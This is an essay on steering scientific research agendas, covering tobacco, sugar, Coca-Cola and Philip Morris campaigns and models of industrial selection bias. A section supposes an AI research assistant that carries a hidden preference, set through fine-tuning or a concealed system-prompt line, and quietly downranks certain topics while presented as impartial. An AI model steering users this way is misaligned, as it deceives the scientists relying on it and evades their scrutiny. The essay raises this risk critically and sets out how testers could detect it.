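# Using AI to Steer What Scientists Investigate

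## What does it mean to steer what scientists investigate?

A research agenda is the set of questions that a scientific community works on and the share of effort that each question gets. Most research agendas are unwritten and result from many separate decisions by scientists, funders, journal editors and university departments. Anyone who can influence enough of those decisions can change what a field learns. Steering means doing this deliberately to serve one's own interests, as tobacco and sugar companies did in the twentieth century by funding research. A newer worry is that whoever controls a popular AI assistant can slightly influence a very large number of these decisions at once, because scientists use these language-model systems to search literature, suggest ideas, plan, analyse and write.

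Researchers can map a field's agenda by counting the terms its papers use. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (Testoni, García Carrillo et al., 2021) did this for health and biomedical science, using the titles, keywords and abstracts of 95,415 papers published between 1999 and 2018 in the field's 30 highest-impact journals. About 40% of the most frequent terms belonged to molecular and cell biology, 15% to cancer and 8% to cardiovascular disease. Terms related to pathogens or the environment made up 1% or less. The map covers only elite journals, so it barely reflects the work of, for example, a virologist who publishes in specialist journals.

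### How a research agenda forms

Steering what scientists investigate begins with someone choosing a question. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and found that those exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the same report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine ideas, and about 23% of the messages about ideas asked it to come up with research questions. In most of the other messages about ideas, the scientist supplied the problem or the idea. The figures are probably lower for scientists in general, because those in the study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan.

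Reading comes next, or at the same time, and determines which problems look settled and which look open. Assistants now find and summarise papers; reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages in that sample. If a summary leaves out a paper, a busy reader may never learn that the paper exists.

*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how researchers use AI to draft funding proposals, and how language models are starting to help funders check that applicants comply with policy and review what a scientist has contributed. In the laboratory, "self-driving" systems run and optimise chemical and biological experiments. Anthropic (2026) has launched Claude Science, an app that combines the tools, software packages and computing that researchers commonly use. What such an app includes matters more than it may seem, since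 people tend to do the analysis that is easy.

Peer review, in which other specialists judge a manuscript, determines what enters the scientific record. Several physics publishers have piloted AI checks of citations, metadata and ethics compliance. Reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. According to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, more than a quarter of the scientists in the ChatGPT sample had it assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this.

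Published work still has to attract citations, which guide later readers and count towards researchers' careers. An AI assistant that writes a literature review also chooses which papers to cite, and sometimes cites papers that don't exist.

Last, a research topic dies out if it attracts no students. *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026) reports a survey with more than 10,400 responses, in which about 48% of early-career researchers regularly used AI to gather information or to improve and edit papers, compared with about 34% of senior researchers. Early-career researchers are also the least likely to notice that something has been left out. *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) points out that newcomers to a field may not know which questions to ask.

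These stages influence one another. Well-cited work makes the next proposal on the same topic easier to fund, and funded topics attract students, so a small early bias can grow. It can also cancel out, because different people with different prejudices have traditionally made the decisions at each stage. AI weakens that protection if the same few models are used at several stages, and general-purpose models already made up 75.9% of the tools respondents named in the survey 冯 describes.

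### Steering, suppression and drift

Covert steering is steering whose existence or purpose is hidden from the scientists it affects. Suppression is steering that makes a line of inquiry stop, shrink or never start. Drift is a change in the research agenda that nobody intended. It can happen, for example, when many scientists use the same tool. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported a "tilt toward safer questions", which would be drift unless somebody intended it.

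Steering and drift can leave a field looking the same, so a map of its topics can't show which one occurred. Telling them apart requires evidence of intent, such as a memo, an instruction or a payment. The distinction is less clear when a company discovers a drift in its own product that suits its interests and decides to leave it alone. The company has arguably started to steer by making that decision.

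Nutrition research also has two kinds of bias that need to be distinguished. One is the funding effect, which skews the answers that studies reach, because sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor in their conclusions. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, gave an example in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Industry-sponsored studies of dairy and cardiovascular disease showed a larger effect, in dairy's favour, while the other studies taken together showed almost none.

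Agenda bias is a skew in which questions get asked. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of trials of nutritional treatments for obesity. Industry-sponsored trials were more likely than others to manipulate specific nutrients, and less likely to test changes in how people eat. Even if every one of those trials were flawless, a committee drawing up public policy would find plenty of good evidence on fortifying food but not much on taxing it, restricting its advertising or changing how manufacturers process it. The pattern extends beyond food, and the University of Sydney (2018) reported a review in which 19 of 36 articles, from several fields, showed industry favouring research on things that companies can sell. In an extreme case, none of the peer-reviewed projects that tobacco companies funded through their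 Center for Indoor Air Research dealt with secondhand smoke.

### Why steering is hard to see

Other scientists can check a biased answer by repeating the study. They can sometimes even detect a study that a sponsor has suppressed. Bero and her collaborators were able to count seven unpublished trials among 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain because the trials had left internal documents. A study that nobody proposed leaves no protocol, data or rejected manuscript for others to find.

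Sociologists call part of this gap "undone science", meaning research that social movements or civil society groups identify as worthwhile but that stays unfunded, incomplete or ignored (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010, *Undone Science*). In one of the paper's cases, campaigners against chlorinated chemicals argued that a century of commercial momentum had pushed research and development towards chlorine, and that a whole range of alternatives might otherwise exist now. One informant, who opposed phasing chlorine out, more or less agreed, using the phrase "captives of our past". Yet nobody can list the missing chemicals or say how many would have worked. The definition also covers a gap only once some group has noticed it and complained, so it misses cases where research is suppressed so successfully that nobody complains.

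Nobody knows what the agenda would otherwise have been, and the available substitutes for this missing baseline are poor. Testoni and colleagues compare research topics with causes of death and find respiratory, diarrhoeal and infectious diseases badly underrepresented. The comparison cannot rule out that a field may neglect a deadly disease because no good method for studying it exists yet. Testoni and colleagues also suggest that more work on pathogens might have left the world better prepared for epidemics, but concede that this is difficult to assess.

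Asking scientists does not settle the question either, since they may be unaware of outside influences on their choice of topic. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views, quotes one who calls the bias "subtle and pervasive", but this is an impression rather than a measurement. Testoni and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by mapping which institutions publish together. Between 2009 and 2018 the drug company Roche had direct links to 11 institutions in four separate clusters, up from a single link in the decade before. The increase is equally consistent with growing influence and with companies and universities having become interested in the same molecules for the same reasons. Other researchers have concluded that commercial ties have not significantly skewed academic agendas, and the dispute is hard to settle without a baseline.

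### Steering and ordinary priority-setting

A serious objection is that if every choice about what to study counts as steering, the word covers all of science policy and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Money and careers are finite, so somebody has to choose, and funders, governments and companies do so openly all the time. Major science funders are prioritising AI as an area of study, and the US government's Genesis Mission aims to use AI to speed up scientific breakthroughs. Bero accepts that sponsors can fund whatever study they want. Grundy and colleagues say that corporate research has "undoubtedly contributed to innovation", and *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who write systematic reviews, grants that industry also pays for reviews that answer useful questions.

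The objection is correct that no field has ever had an agenda free of influence. We therefore have to judge steering by how it is done, rather than by whether it departs from some natural agenda. Three features mark the cases that deserve suspicion: the steering is concealed, it serves an interest at odds with its stated purpose, and there is no way to appeal it.

Concealment means the affected scientists cannot find out that someone is shaping their choices, or why. Concealment alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since journals hide reviewers' names and armies classify research for reasons they state publicly.

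The test of interest is whether the shaping serves the purpose that its author professes. A drug company that tests its own drug is pursuing an interest that everyone knows about. By contrast, a literature-search assistant fails the test if its operator sells it as impartial but has instructed it to rank studies of the operator's own products lower. Steering need not be secret, since a sponsor can also fail the test openly by announcing a programme "for public health" that excludes the obvious health question.

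A route of appeal is a way to contest a choice about what gets investigated. A scientist turned down by one funder can apply to another, and voters can vote out a government whose priorities they dislike. But a scientist whose AI assistant never brings up a topic does not know there is anything to contest.

Canadian cannabis research illustrates how the tests apply. Grundy and colleagues explain that the country's drug rules leave researchers dependent on cannabis companies for trial material and bar clinical trials of products sold in shops. This surely affects which questions get answered. But the rules are public, their stated aim is the quality of the material, and parliament can change them. Unless somebody wrote them to protect the companies, this is regulation with a side effect, possibly a bad one. The tests do not measure whether an agenda is wise, and they apply to ministries as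 much as to firms. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* summarises a review prompted by the concern that government involvement can jeopardise research integrity. A case with all three features is covert steering on any reasonable reading, but one feature alone is seldom enough to decide.

### Where an AI system could hold a hidden preference

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts well which fragment of text comes next. The model answers a question by predicting one fragment after another, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The content of the training text already affects which research topics the model readily brings up, and any resulting bias is at least as likely to be unintended as planned.

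Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model polite or good at chemistry. The same procedure could make a model respond unenthusiastically to a particular hypothesis. That preference would be spread across the model's weights, so an inspector would have no written instruction to read.

A simpler method is to use the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator (the company or institution offering the assistant) places before the user's messages. Users normally do not see it. With one line, the operator could instruct the assistant to favour some topics over others. The operator need not be the developer, and can add the line and delete it the same day without altering the model. Many assistants also use a search engine, and a preference could be built into how it ranks papers.

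Chance makes any of these hard to notice from inside a conversation. Suppose an assistant mentions a certain chemical hazard in ten of every hundred lists of research ideas, and a hidden instruction cuts this to six. No user sees anything odd, because most lists never included the hazard anyway. As in chemistry, the user has no baseline for comparison. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without chlorine to get one, but a tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times with and without a given instruction, if the tester has access to the system scientists actually use.

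## How have companies steered research, and how were they found out?

Accounts of past steering rely mostly on documents that companies did not expect outsiders to read. Tobacco companies left by far the largest collection. US lawsuits in the 1990s led to the publication of more than 70 million pages of their internal documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of what happens to researchers who take alcohol industry money early in their careers. Far fewer documents are available from other industries, and the best-documented sugar case relies on the files of one chemistry professor.

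### Tobacco

By 1950, studies in medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, the chief executives of the biggest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The companies would pay for research and publicize the views of scientists who doubted the link, to keep a controversy going.

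The tobacco industry did much of its steering by choosing which questions to fund. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), a review of how corporations influence science, describes how the industry funded research on other possible causes of cancer, including hormones and "nervous tension". A study of hormones could be well designed and honestly reported and still help the sponsor, because none of its possible results would count against cigarettes. Legg and colleagues call this "safe" research. The tactic is also called industrial distraction when its purpose is to draw attention away from a product's harm.

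In the 1980s, the tobacco companies did the same with secondhand smoke. Their Center for Indoor Air Research funded studies of general indoor air quality, and the industry cited the findings to persuade legislators that other substances in indoor air did more harm than secondhand smoke. This made it harder to develop smoking rules.

Companies have also suppressed or avoided research that could hurt sales. Philip Morris secretly studied nicotine addiction in rats, and when the results were unwelcome, it ordered the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never publish. Lawyers advised British American Tobacco not to do any research in countries they considered favorable to plaintiffs, including Canada, Germany and Brazil.

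The industry also tried to change what would count as a finding. A relative risk of 2 means that people exposed to something are twice as likely to fall ill as people who are not. In a campaign for "good epidemiology", tobacco companies urged regulators to disregard any relative risk of 2 or less. Secondhand smoke has a relative risk of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so regulators would have disregarded both. The companies lobbied to have the rule written into European regulation, but failed. If they had succeeded, scientists would have had little reason to propose studies of small risks to very large numbers of people.

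The documents also revealed what the industry had done in other countries. Thilo Grüning, then a visiting research fellow at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and his co-authors used them to trace the German industry's funding of scientists from the 1970s through the 1990s. They sorted the resulting distortions into five kinds. Roughly, suppression means stopping unwelcome work or keeping it unpublished, dilution means surrounding it with friendlier studies so that it carries less weight, distraction means moving attention to other causes, concealment means hiding the company's part in the research, and manipulation means interfering with how scientists design and report a study. Manipulation mainly skews answers, while distraction and dilution can change what a field studies even if every paper is accurate.

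The German scientists who had taken the money disagreed. The Scientist's *German scientists asked to drop tobacco funds* reports their argument that it had no influence on their work, and Grüning's view that such funding "always creates biased and distorted science". "Always" is too strong, but the scientists' denial does not settle much either. If a company picks someone already working on a harmless question, it has no need to influence them afterwards. The scientist can truthfully report total freedom while this kind of selection fills the field with harmless questions.

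Whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed all this about forty years after the committee was founded. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, an analysis of tobacco companies' presence at scientific events, a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, and in 2006 a US judge banned American tobacco companies from re-creating them.

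### Sugar and the war on tooth decay

The sugar industry set up a research body, the Sugar Research Foundation, eleven years before the tobacco industry did. Its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the tobacco industry's research committee in 1954. In *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) used the sugar industry's internal papers to trace its dealings with the National Institute of Dental Research, the US government's main funder of research on teeth.

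The foundation never denied that sugar damages teeth. Its 1950 annual report acknowledged evidence against sugar and gave the aim of its dental research as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". This policy was workable until 1966, when the institute began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. The institute's scientists had identified one species of mouth bacterium as a major cause of decay. Sucrose, or ordinary table sugar, looked worse than other sugars because the bacterium turns it into dextrans, sticky molecules that help the bacterium cling to teeth. Another institute scientist, Robert Stephan, was developing an animal test to rank foods by how much decay they cause. This was probably the institute's most dangerous project for a sugar company, because foods containing sucrose were likely to rank highest.

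The industry put some money into alternatives. Between 1967 and 1970 the foundation gave $12,000 to a project at the Royal College of Surgeons of England that used monkeys to develop a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up dextrans. Chocolate and confectionery companies paid most of the project's annual budget of $120,000. The institute had already tried both ideas on rodents, and by 1962 its scientists suggested that something other than a vaccine would be needed. A 1968 newspaper article about the monkeys named the charity that had paid for their building but did not mention the sugar and chocolate companies.

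Access seems to have mattered more than money. In 1968 the foundation reorganised as the International Sugar Research Foundation, moved its headquarters from New York to Bethesda, near the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and appointed a former head of an NIH grants section as its president. In October 1969 it convened a panel of experts on tooth decay. The panel included eight of the nine members of the committee that was choosing the government programme's priorities. The ninth was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had helped to identify sucrose as the worst cause of tooth decay.

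Late that year the industry sent the government committee a report on research priorities. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the call for research that launched the National Caries Program in 1971 ("caries" means tooth decay). They found that 78% of the industry's report had gone into the call. Of the call's 274 lines on the institute's priorities, 110 (40%) came from the industry's report, about a third of them word for word.

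The call left out Stephan's kind of food test. At a workshop in March 1970, a year before the call came out, committee member Basil Bibby had reviewed twelve ways of measuring how much decay a food causes. Others had agreed that a quick screening method was needed, and nobody had argued against pursuing one. Bibby recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on the subject, and that no American group could do significant work on it without the institute's money.

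The programme did not eradicate tooth decay. By 1976 mouth rinses containing the enzyme had failed in people, and by 1978 the institute had stopped trials of another favoured idea, adding phosphates to food. Protective sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth did better. The institute returned to the food test in 1977, and soon afterwards regulators proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause decay. The proposals failed. Industry lobbying was a major reason, and the lack of an accepted test was another.

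The shared text is very good evidence that the industry had access, but weaker evidence that it changed anybody's mind. In September 1969, before the industry had submitted anything, the institute's scientific director told a sugar industry symposium that eliminating sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure". Most of the government committee had also sat on the industry's panel, so some of the copied lines may record advice that the committee's own members had originally given. Kearns and colleagues concede that they do not know why the institute took this view, as they had a single set of industry papers and could not interview the people involved. They do establish that the industry helped to word a public research agenda, and that the agenda lacked the project most threatening to the industry.

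The discovery was partly luck. In 2010 Cristin Kearns searched Google for "International Sugar Research Foundation" and "archives" and found an inventory of the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the foundation until his death in 1971. UCSF (2015) recounts that Adams had left his papers to the University of Illinois library. They included 319 relevant documents, totaling 1,551 pages. The papers had been there for decades, and Kearns found them without a court order or a leak.

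### Was there a sugar conspiracy?

Kearns and other colleagues also wrote about a separate episode, the sugar industry's payments to nutrition scientists at Harvard in the 1960s. They argued that the industry had used these scientists to play down sugar's part in heart disease and shift the blame to fat. This became the better-known story. *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018), by two historians of public health, disputes it but does not address the dental programme.

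CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their case. Drawing on archives and oral history, they argue that evidence for a successful conspiracy is lacking. According to a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *The reality behind the ‘Big Sugar’ conspiracy theory*, suspicion of dietary fat already prevailed among leading scientists by the 1960s and "was based on extensive research". So the industry was funding mainstream researchers who were doing sound work by the standards of the day and would probably have reached the same conclusions without it. The piece also quotes the Harvard nutritionist Walter Willett, who defended Mark Hegsted, one of the funded scientists, as having "a record for standing up to industry interests". In *I study the history of scientific debates over the health risks*,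 an online question-and-answer session, Johns repeats that there was no "smoking gun".

In *The sugar industry’s influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied that the criticism was based on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

Johns and Oppenheimer are probably right that sugar money did not create the case against fat, which had wide support and other sources of funding. Showing that the funded scientists were honest and mainstream answers an accusation of corruption, but a sponsor can also steer research by finding honest scientists whose views suit it and helping them produce more, as makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats did. Neither side has measured whether the sugar industry's payments reduced attention to the sugar hypothesis.

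### Coca-Cola and the energy balance

The Global Energy Balance Network, a non-profit organisation of academics, was much shorter-lived. It was founded in 2014, with money from Coca-Cola, to fight obesity. Its leaders argued that the public and the press paid too much attention to food and drink and too little to exercise. In August 2015 Anahad O'Connor reported the company's backing in The New York Times, and the network had closed by the end of the year.

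Coca-Cola responded to the scandal by publishing lists of the research and organisations it funded. Campaigners used freedom-of-information requests to obtain emails from public universities. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites an analysis of emails between Coca-Cola executives and leaders of the International Life Sciences Institute, an industry-backed scientific organisation. According to that analysis, the industry influenced how evidence was produced and summarised, partly through its relationships with scientific bodies and opinion leaders.

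The published lists let researchers count topics. Alice Fabbri, a researcher at the University of Sydney, and her colleagues looked at the websites of the ten companies that control most of the packaged food and drink market. Only Coca-Cola and Mars gave enough detail to trace individual projects to papers. The 37 projects that qualified produced 204 publications. Akl and Khamis report that about 40% dealt with physical activity and about 10% with highly processed food, which both companies sell. Only 2% looked at overall dietary patterns.

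These figures fit industrial distraction but do not prove it. Exercise matters to health, so there are good reasons to study it. Fabbri's team had no comparison group of studies with other funding, and nearly all the papers on exercise came from Coca-Cola's projects, since 23 of Mars's 24 papers were about nutrients. The team's earlier analysis of obesity trials did compare industry-funded trials with the rest, but the difference in topics was not statistically significant. Missing disclosures may have blurred that comparison. In the later sample, 31% of the papers from company-funded projects mentioned no link to the company, so sorting papers by declared funding will misclassify many of them.

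Akl and Khamis cite a study of Spanish health organisations that received Coca-Cola money between 2010 and 2016. It found that 70% of the articles these organisations published focused on inactivity rather than sugar as a cause of obesity. A systematic review described in a presentation at the National Academies found 389 Coca-Cola-sponsored studies in 169 journals between 2008 and 2016. The company's transparency initiative had disclosed only about 5% of them.

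About a tenth of the papers in Fabbri's sample were about the conduct of research, such as the quality of published reviews on sugary drinks. Their criticisms may be fair. But tobacco companies had also taken a strong interest in raising standards of proof, and a sponsor gains whenever researchers spend time arguing about whether the evidence against its product is good enough.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

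The American ban on re-creating the old tobacco research bodies did not cover Philip Morris International. In September 2017 the company launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which it presented as an independent scientific organisation, and pledged nearly a billion dollars to it. The company disclosed this funding itself.

The original 2018 pledge agreement made the money conditional on work on "tobacco harm reduction", which in practice meant focusing on products such as e-cigarettes rather than broader measures to control tobacco. It also described the foundation as free from the company's influence. The 2020 revision changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that nothing prevented the foundation from exchanging information with its donor.

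Researchers who tracked the foundation until September 2021 gathered more than 700 items, mostly public documents. They found that its conduct closely resembled the industry's earlier conduct and included all seven types of "safe" research that Legg and colleagues list. Some of that resemblance comes from the method, because the researchers used Legg's list as their checklist and two of them had helped to write it. The individual incidents are more persuasive. In 2020 a journal published a special issue of nine papers on the international tobacco control treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. The editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the foundation, which the journal did not declare. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine papers. On a platform where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees,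 who wrote a wholly positive review and declared no conflict of interest.

The foundation hid links further down the funding chain. Several papers did not disclose that the foundation had funded them, and others named the foundation but not its funder. One large grantee set up other organisations whose websites mentioned neither the foundation nor Philip Morris. A journal that refuses tobacco money can enforce its rule only if its editors know where every such organisation gets its income.

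The researchers did not claim that anyone at the foundation meant to serve the company, and they took no position on whether e-cigarettes help smokers. E-cigarettes quite possibly do help, in which case some of the foundation's research was useful, even though a cigarette company had limited its research agenda by contract.

### Patterns across industries

Fabbri also led the 36-article review that the University of Sydney announced in 2018. It was a scoping review, which maps the kinds of studies that exist without combining their results into one estimate. Her team searched three databases up to September 2017. Besides the 19 articles that compared research topics by sponsor, they found ten that surveyed or interviewed researchers and seven that analysed internal company documents.

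Topic counts and interviews are poor evidence of intent. Each count was also a snapshot, so it cannot show whether money changed the topics or went to topics that were already popular. The case that companies deliberately reshaped whole fields to support their legal and policy positions therefore rests on the seven document studies.

Legg and colleagues reviewed 68 pieces of literature and found corporate attempts to influence science in eight sectors, namely alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. They grouped the tactics into five broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific practices. According to their Science for Profit Model, companies use these together to increase the volume, credibility, reach and use of research that suits them, and to reduce all four for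 research that does not.

Several of the tactics don't affect which topics scientists study. One trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal, for example, appeared in six journals under different author names, which made a single result look like a body of evidence. Other tactics directly influence what gets studied. All eight sectors funded "safe" research, but only four were found to have shaped or undermined the research of outside bodies, as the sugar industry did with the dental programme. Akl and Khamis likewise found little on companies' dealings with research funders. Their one example was the tobacco industry's attempt to redirect money away from a report on secondhand smoke by the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

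These counts depend on how much evidence is available about each industry, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking. Tobacco companies used all 19 of the narrower strategies and gambling companies used 10, but tobacco has had decades of scrutiny and millions of published documents, while research on gambling companies is recent. Legg and colleagues warn that a blank in their table means they found no evidence, not that the industry was inactive. They also chose literature partly to fill gaps in the list, and 27 of the 68 items came from expert recommendations. This is a sensible way to build a catalogue of tactics, but it cannot show how often companies use them.

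The alcohol industry, for example, has attracted more concern than study. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* found 161 publications in which researchers discussed the industry's activities, but only a few that had investigated them. Some of the industry's research funding was public knowledge. Five global producers were reportedly paying about two-thirds of the cost of a $100 million trial of alcohol's possible benefits for the heart. The chief executive of one producer said openly that it was funding research at an Irish university because it did not want binge drinking to lead to higher taxes, an arrangement summed up as "enlightened self-interest".

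### How the campaigns came to light

| Campaign | Began | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco Industry Research Committee | 1954 | Whistleblowers and lawsuits in the 1990s | About 40 years |
| German tobacco industry's research funding | 1970s | Researchers studying documents released after US lawsuits | 20 to 30 years |
| Sugar industry and the dental programme | 1967 | A researcher's search of a university archive in 2010, published in 2015 | 43 years to discovery, 48 to publication |
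| Sugar industry and Harvard heart research (significance disputed) | 1960s | Researchers working in archives, published in 2016 | About 50 years |
| Global Energy Balance Network | 2014 | Journalism in 2015, then freedom-of-information requests | About 1 year |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | 2017 | The sponsor's own announcement, then researchers tracking its documents | None for the funding |

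The delays in the table get shorter, but the table includes only campaigns that have been exposed, so it can't show that companies are now found out quickly. A campaign that began in 2017 and takes forty years to surface would not appear in it until 2057. The two recent cases were also unusually easy to expose. Philip Morris International announced its foundation, and many of the academics Coca-Cola worked with were employed by public universities, whose emails, unlike a private company's internal messages, are open to freedom-of-information requests.

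Outsiders can sometimes learn about companies' ties to research and advocacy without secret documents. Akl and Khamis describe a study that compared the drug company Eli Lilly's public register of grants with the websites of the health advocacy groups it had funded. Only a quarter of the groups disclosed the money, and none gave the amount. A more recent study of Portuguese food companies, *Reputation, Co-Regulation, and "Soft Capture"*, found 92 pieces of documentary evidence of companies working with universities, supporting research or sponsoring scientific events. For example, under an arrangement with a medical school, final-year nutrition students helped develop Nestlé's products. Such records show who pays whom, but rarely which questions a company hoped researchers would avoid.

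Researchers have needed internal documents to expose these campaigns, which creates a survivorship problem. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, an examination of an industry study of secondhand smoke, notes that the industry's methods can be examined only because millions of pages of its documents are public. The known campaigns belong to companies that wrote down their aims and then lost control of the documents, because somebody sued them or an adviser left his files to a library. Nobody knows how many others there were. The exposed cases may not be typical in their effects either, because historians write about campaigns that seem to have worked, and records of an attempt that changed nothing may lie unread in the same archive.

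Companies have also had time to learn from those that were caught. The practices that Legg and colleagues list include limiting internal communication about a product's harms and storing scientific documents in ways that would prevent their discovery, both on legal advice. Where that advice worked, later researchers may find nothing.

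## How can a field be steered when every scientist in it is honest?

A sponsor can pick honest scientists whose work already suits its interests, as the German tobacco industry may have done. Historical cases cannot show whether this alone is enough to mislead a whole field, so philosophers of science have simulated communities in which every scientist reasons well and reports honestly, both with and without a sponsor.

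### The antiarrhythmic drugs

The first of these models was prompted by a medical disaster. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. Extra beats can turn into fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills. Large studies had linked 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to arrhythmias, or disturbed heart rhythms. So it was reasonable to expect that suppressing extra beats with a drug would save lives.

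Researchers began testing such drugs in the 1970s. Some counted deaths, while others counted extra heartbeats as a cheaper substitute (a "surrogate endpoint"). According to Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, drug companies mostly funded the second group, which could then run more studies and publish more papers. The papers correctly reported that the drugs suppressed arrhythmia, and doctors started prescribing them.

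The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, finally counted deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Its organisers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients taking them and 16 on placebo, according to the trial's final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991).

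Zocalo Public Square's article says that more than 100,000 patients may have died because of such drugs. That figure is necessarily rough. The trial covered a narrow group of high-risk patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current use, argues that doctors have often extended its results too far, to people with quite different heart conditions.

Not everyone involved behaved impeccably. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the history, drawing on work by the philosopher Bennett Holman. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the companies jointly organised a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth, who led the expert panel with support from several companies, repeatedly prevented critics from opening the question to debate.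 The FDA accepted extra beats, the cheaper measure, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory behind the drugs, had warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. Companies later published the same study in several journals and in some cases hindered the publication of contrary evidence.

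The case therefore can't show that choosing whom to fund was enough by itself. A model can isolate that choice by leaving out the blocked criticism and the duplicate papers.

### Industrial selection

Holman and another philosopher, Justin Bruner, published such a model in 2017 in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. In what they call industrial selection, a sponsor biases a field without corrupting anyone, by funding scientists whose methods already favour the sponsor.

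The model has 20 scientists and two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 45% of the time, but the scientists don't know this. In each round, every scientist tries whichever treatment they think is better, records how often it works and shares the results with colleagues. Everyone then revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. Philosophers had already used this set-up to study how scientists reach agreement, and Holman and Bruner made three changes to it.

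Their first change was to let methods differ. Each scientist sees each treatment succeed at a personal rate, drawn at random from a bell curve around the true rate. Someone who sees B succeed 52% of the time will truthfully report that it beats A. Like a researcher who counts extra heartbeats instead of deaths, this scientist has chosen a defensible method and can't know in advance that it favors one treatment.

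Scientists also differ in how much they produce, and they enter and leave the field. Each newcomer adopts the method of a scientist already in the field, chosen with probability proportional to that scientist's output. This is a fair first approximation because productive laboratories train more students.

The company, which sells B, then funds every scientist whose method makes B's rate look higher than it is by more than a threshold T. With T set at 0.03, anyone whose personal rate for B exceeds 0.48 gets funded. Funding only raises a scientist's output, by an amount F. It doesn't change anyone's methods, results or opinions.

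Suppose each of the 20 scientists has an output of 75, and five of them use a method that favours B. The five produce 375 of the field's 1,500 units, so a newcomer has a 25% chance of adopting their method. If the company adds 100 to the output of each of the five, they produce 875 of 2,000 units, and the newcomer's chance rises to about 44%. If newcomers replace the whole field and the company funds everyone who uses the method, the method's share rises to about 64% in the next generation and 81% in the one after. The odds of a newcomer adopting the method grow by a factor of 175/75, or about 2.3, each generation.

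Holman and Bruner ran the model with F at 0 (no company money), 20 and 100, and the share of scientists using the better treatment fell with each increase. The company did damage even when both F and T were small. The damage grew with the variety of methods in the field, which some philosophers had recommended as a protection against bias.

Variety matters in this model because the company cannot create a favourable method and has to find a scientist who already uses one. If personal success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, only about one scientist in 740 has a rate for B above 0.48, so a field of 20 will probably contain nobody worth funding. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27% of scientists are above 0.48, which is five or six people out of 20.

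In a later paper, *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that the company in the model knows far too much. No sponsor can look up the exact rate at which a scientist's method will favour its product, since the scientists don't know it themselves. The paper replaces this company with one that starts out ignorant and learns by trial and error. It funds some of 100 scientists and becomes more likely to fund again those whose results it liked. It makes half its choices at random, to avoid committing too early to scientists who were merely lucky.

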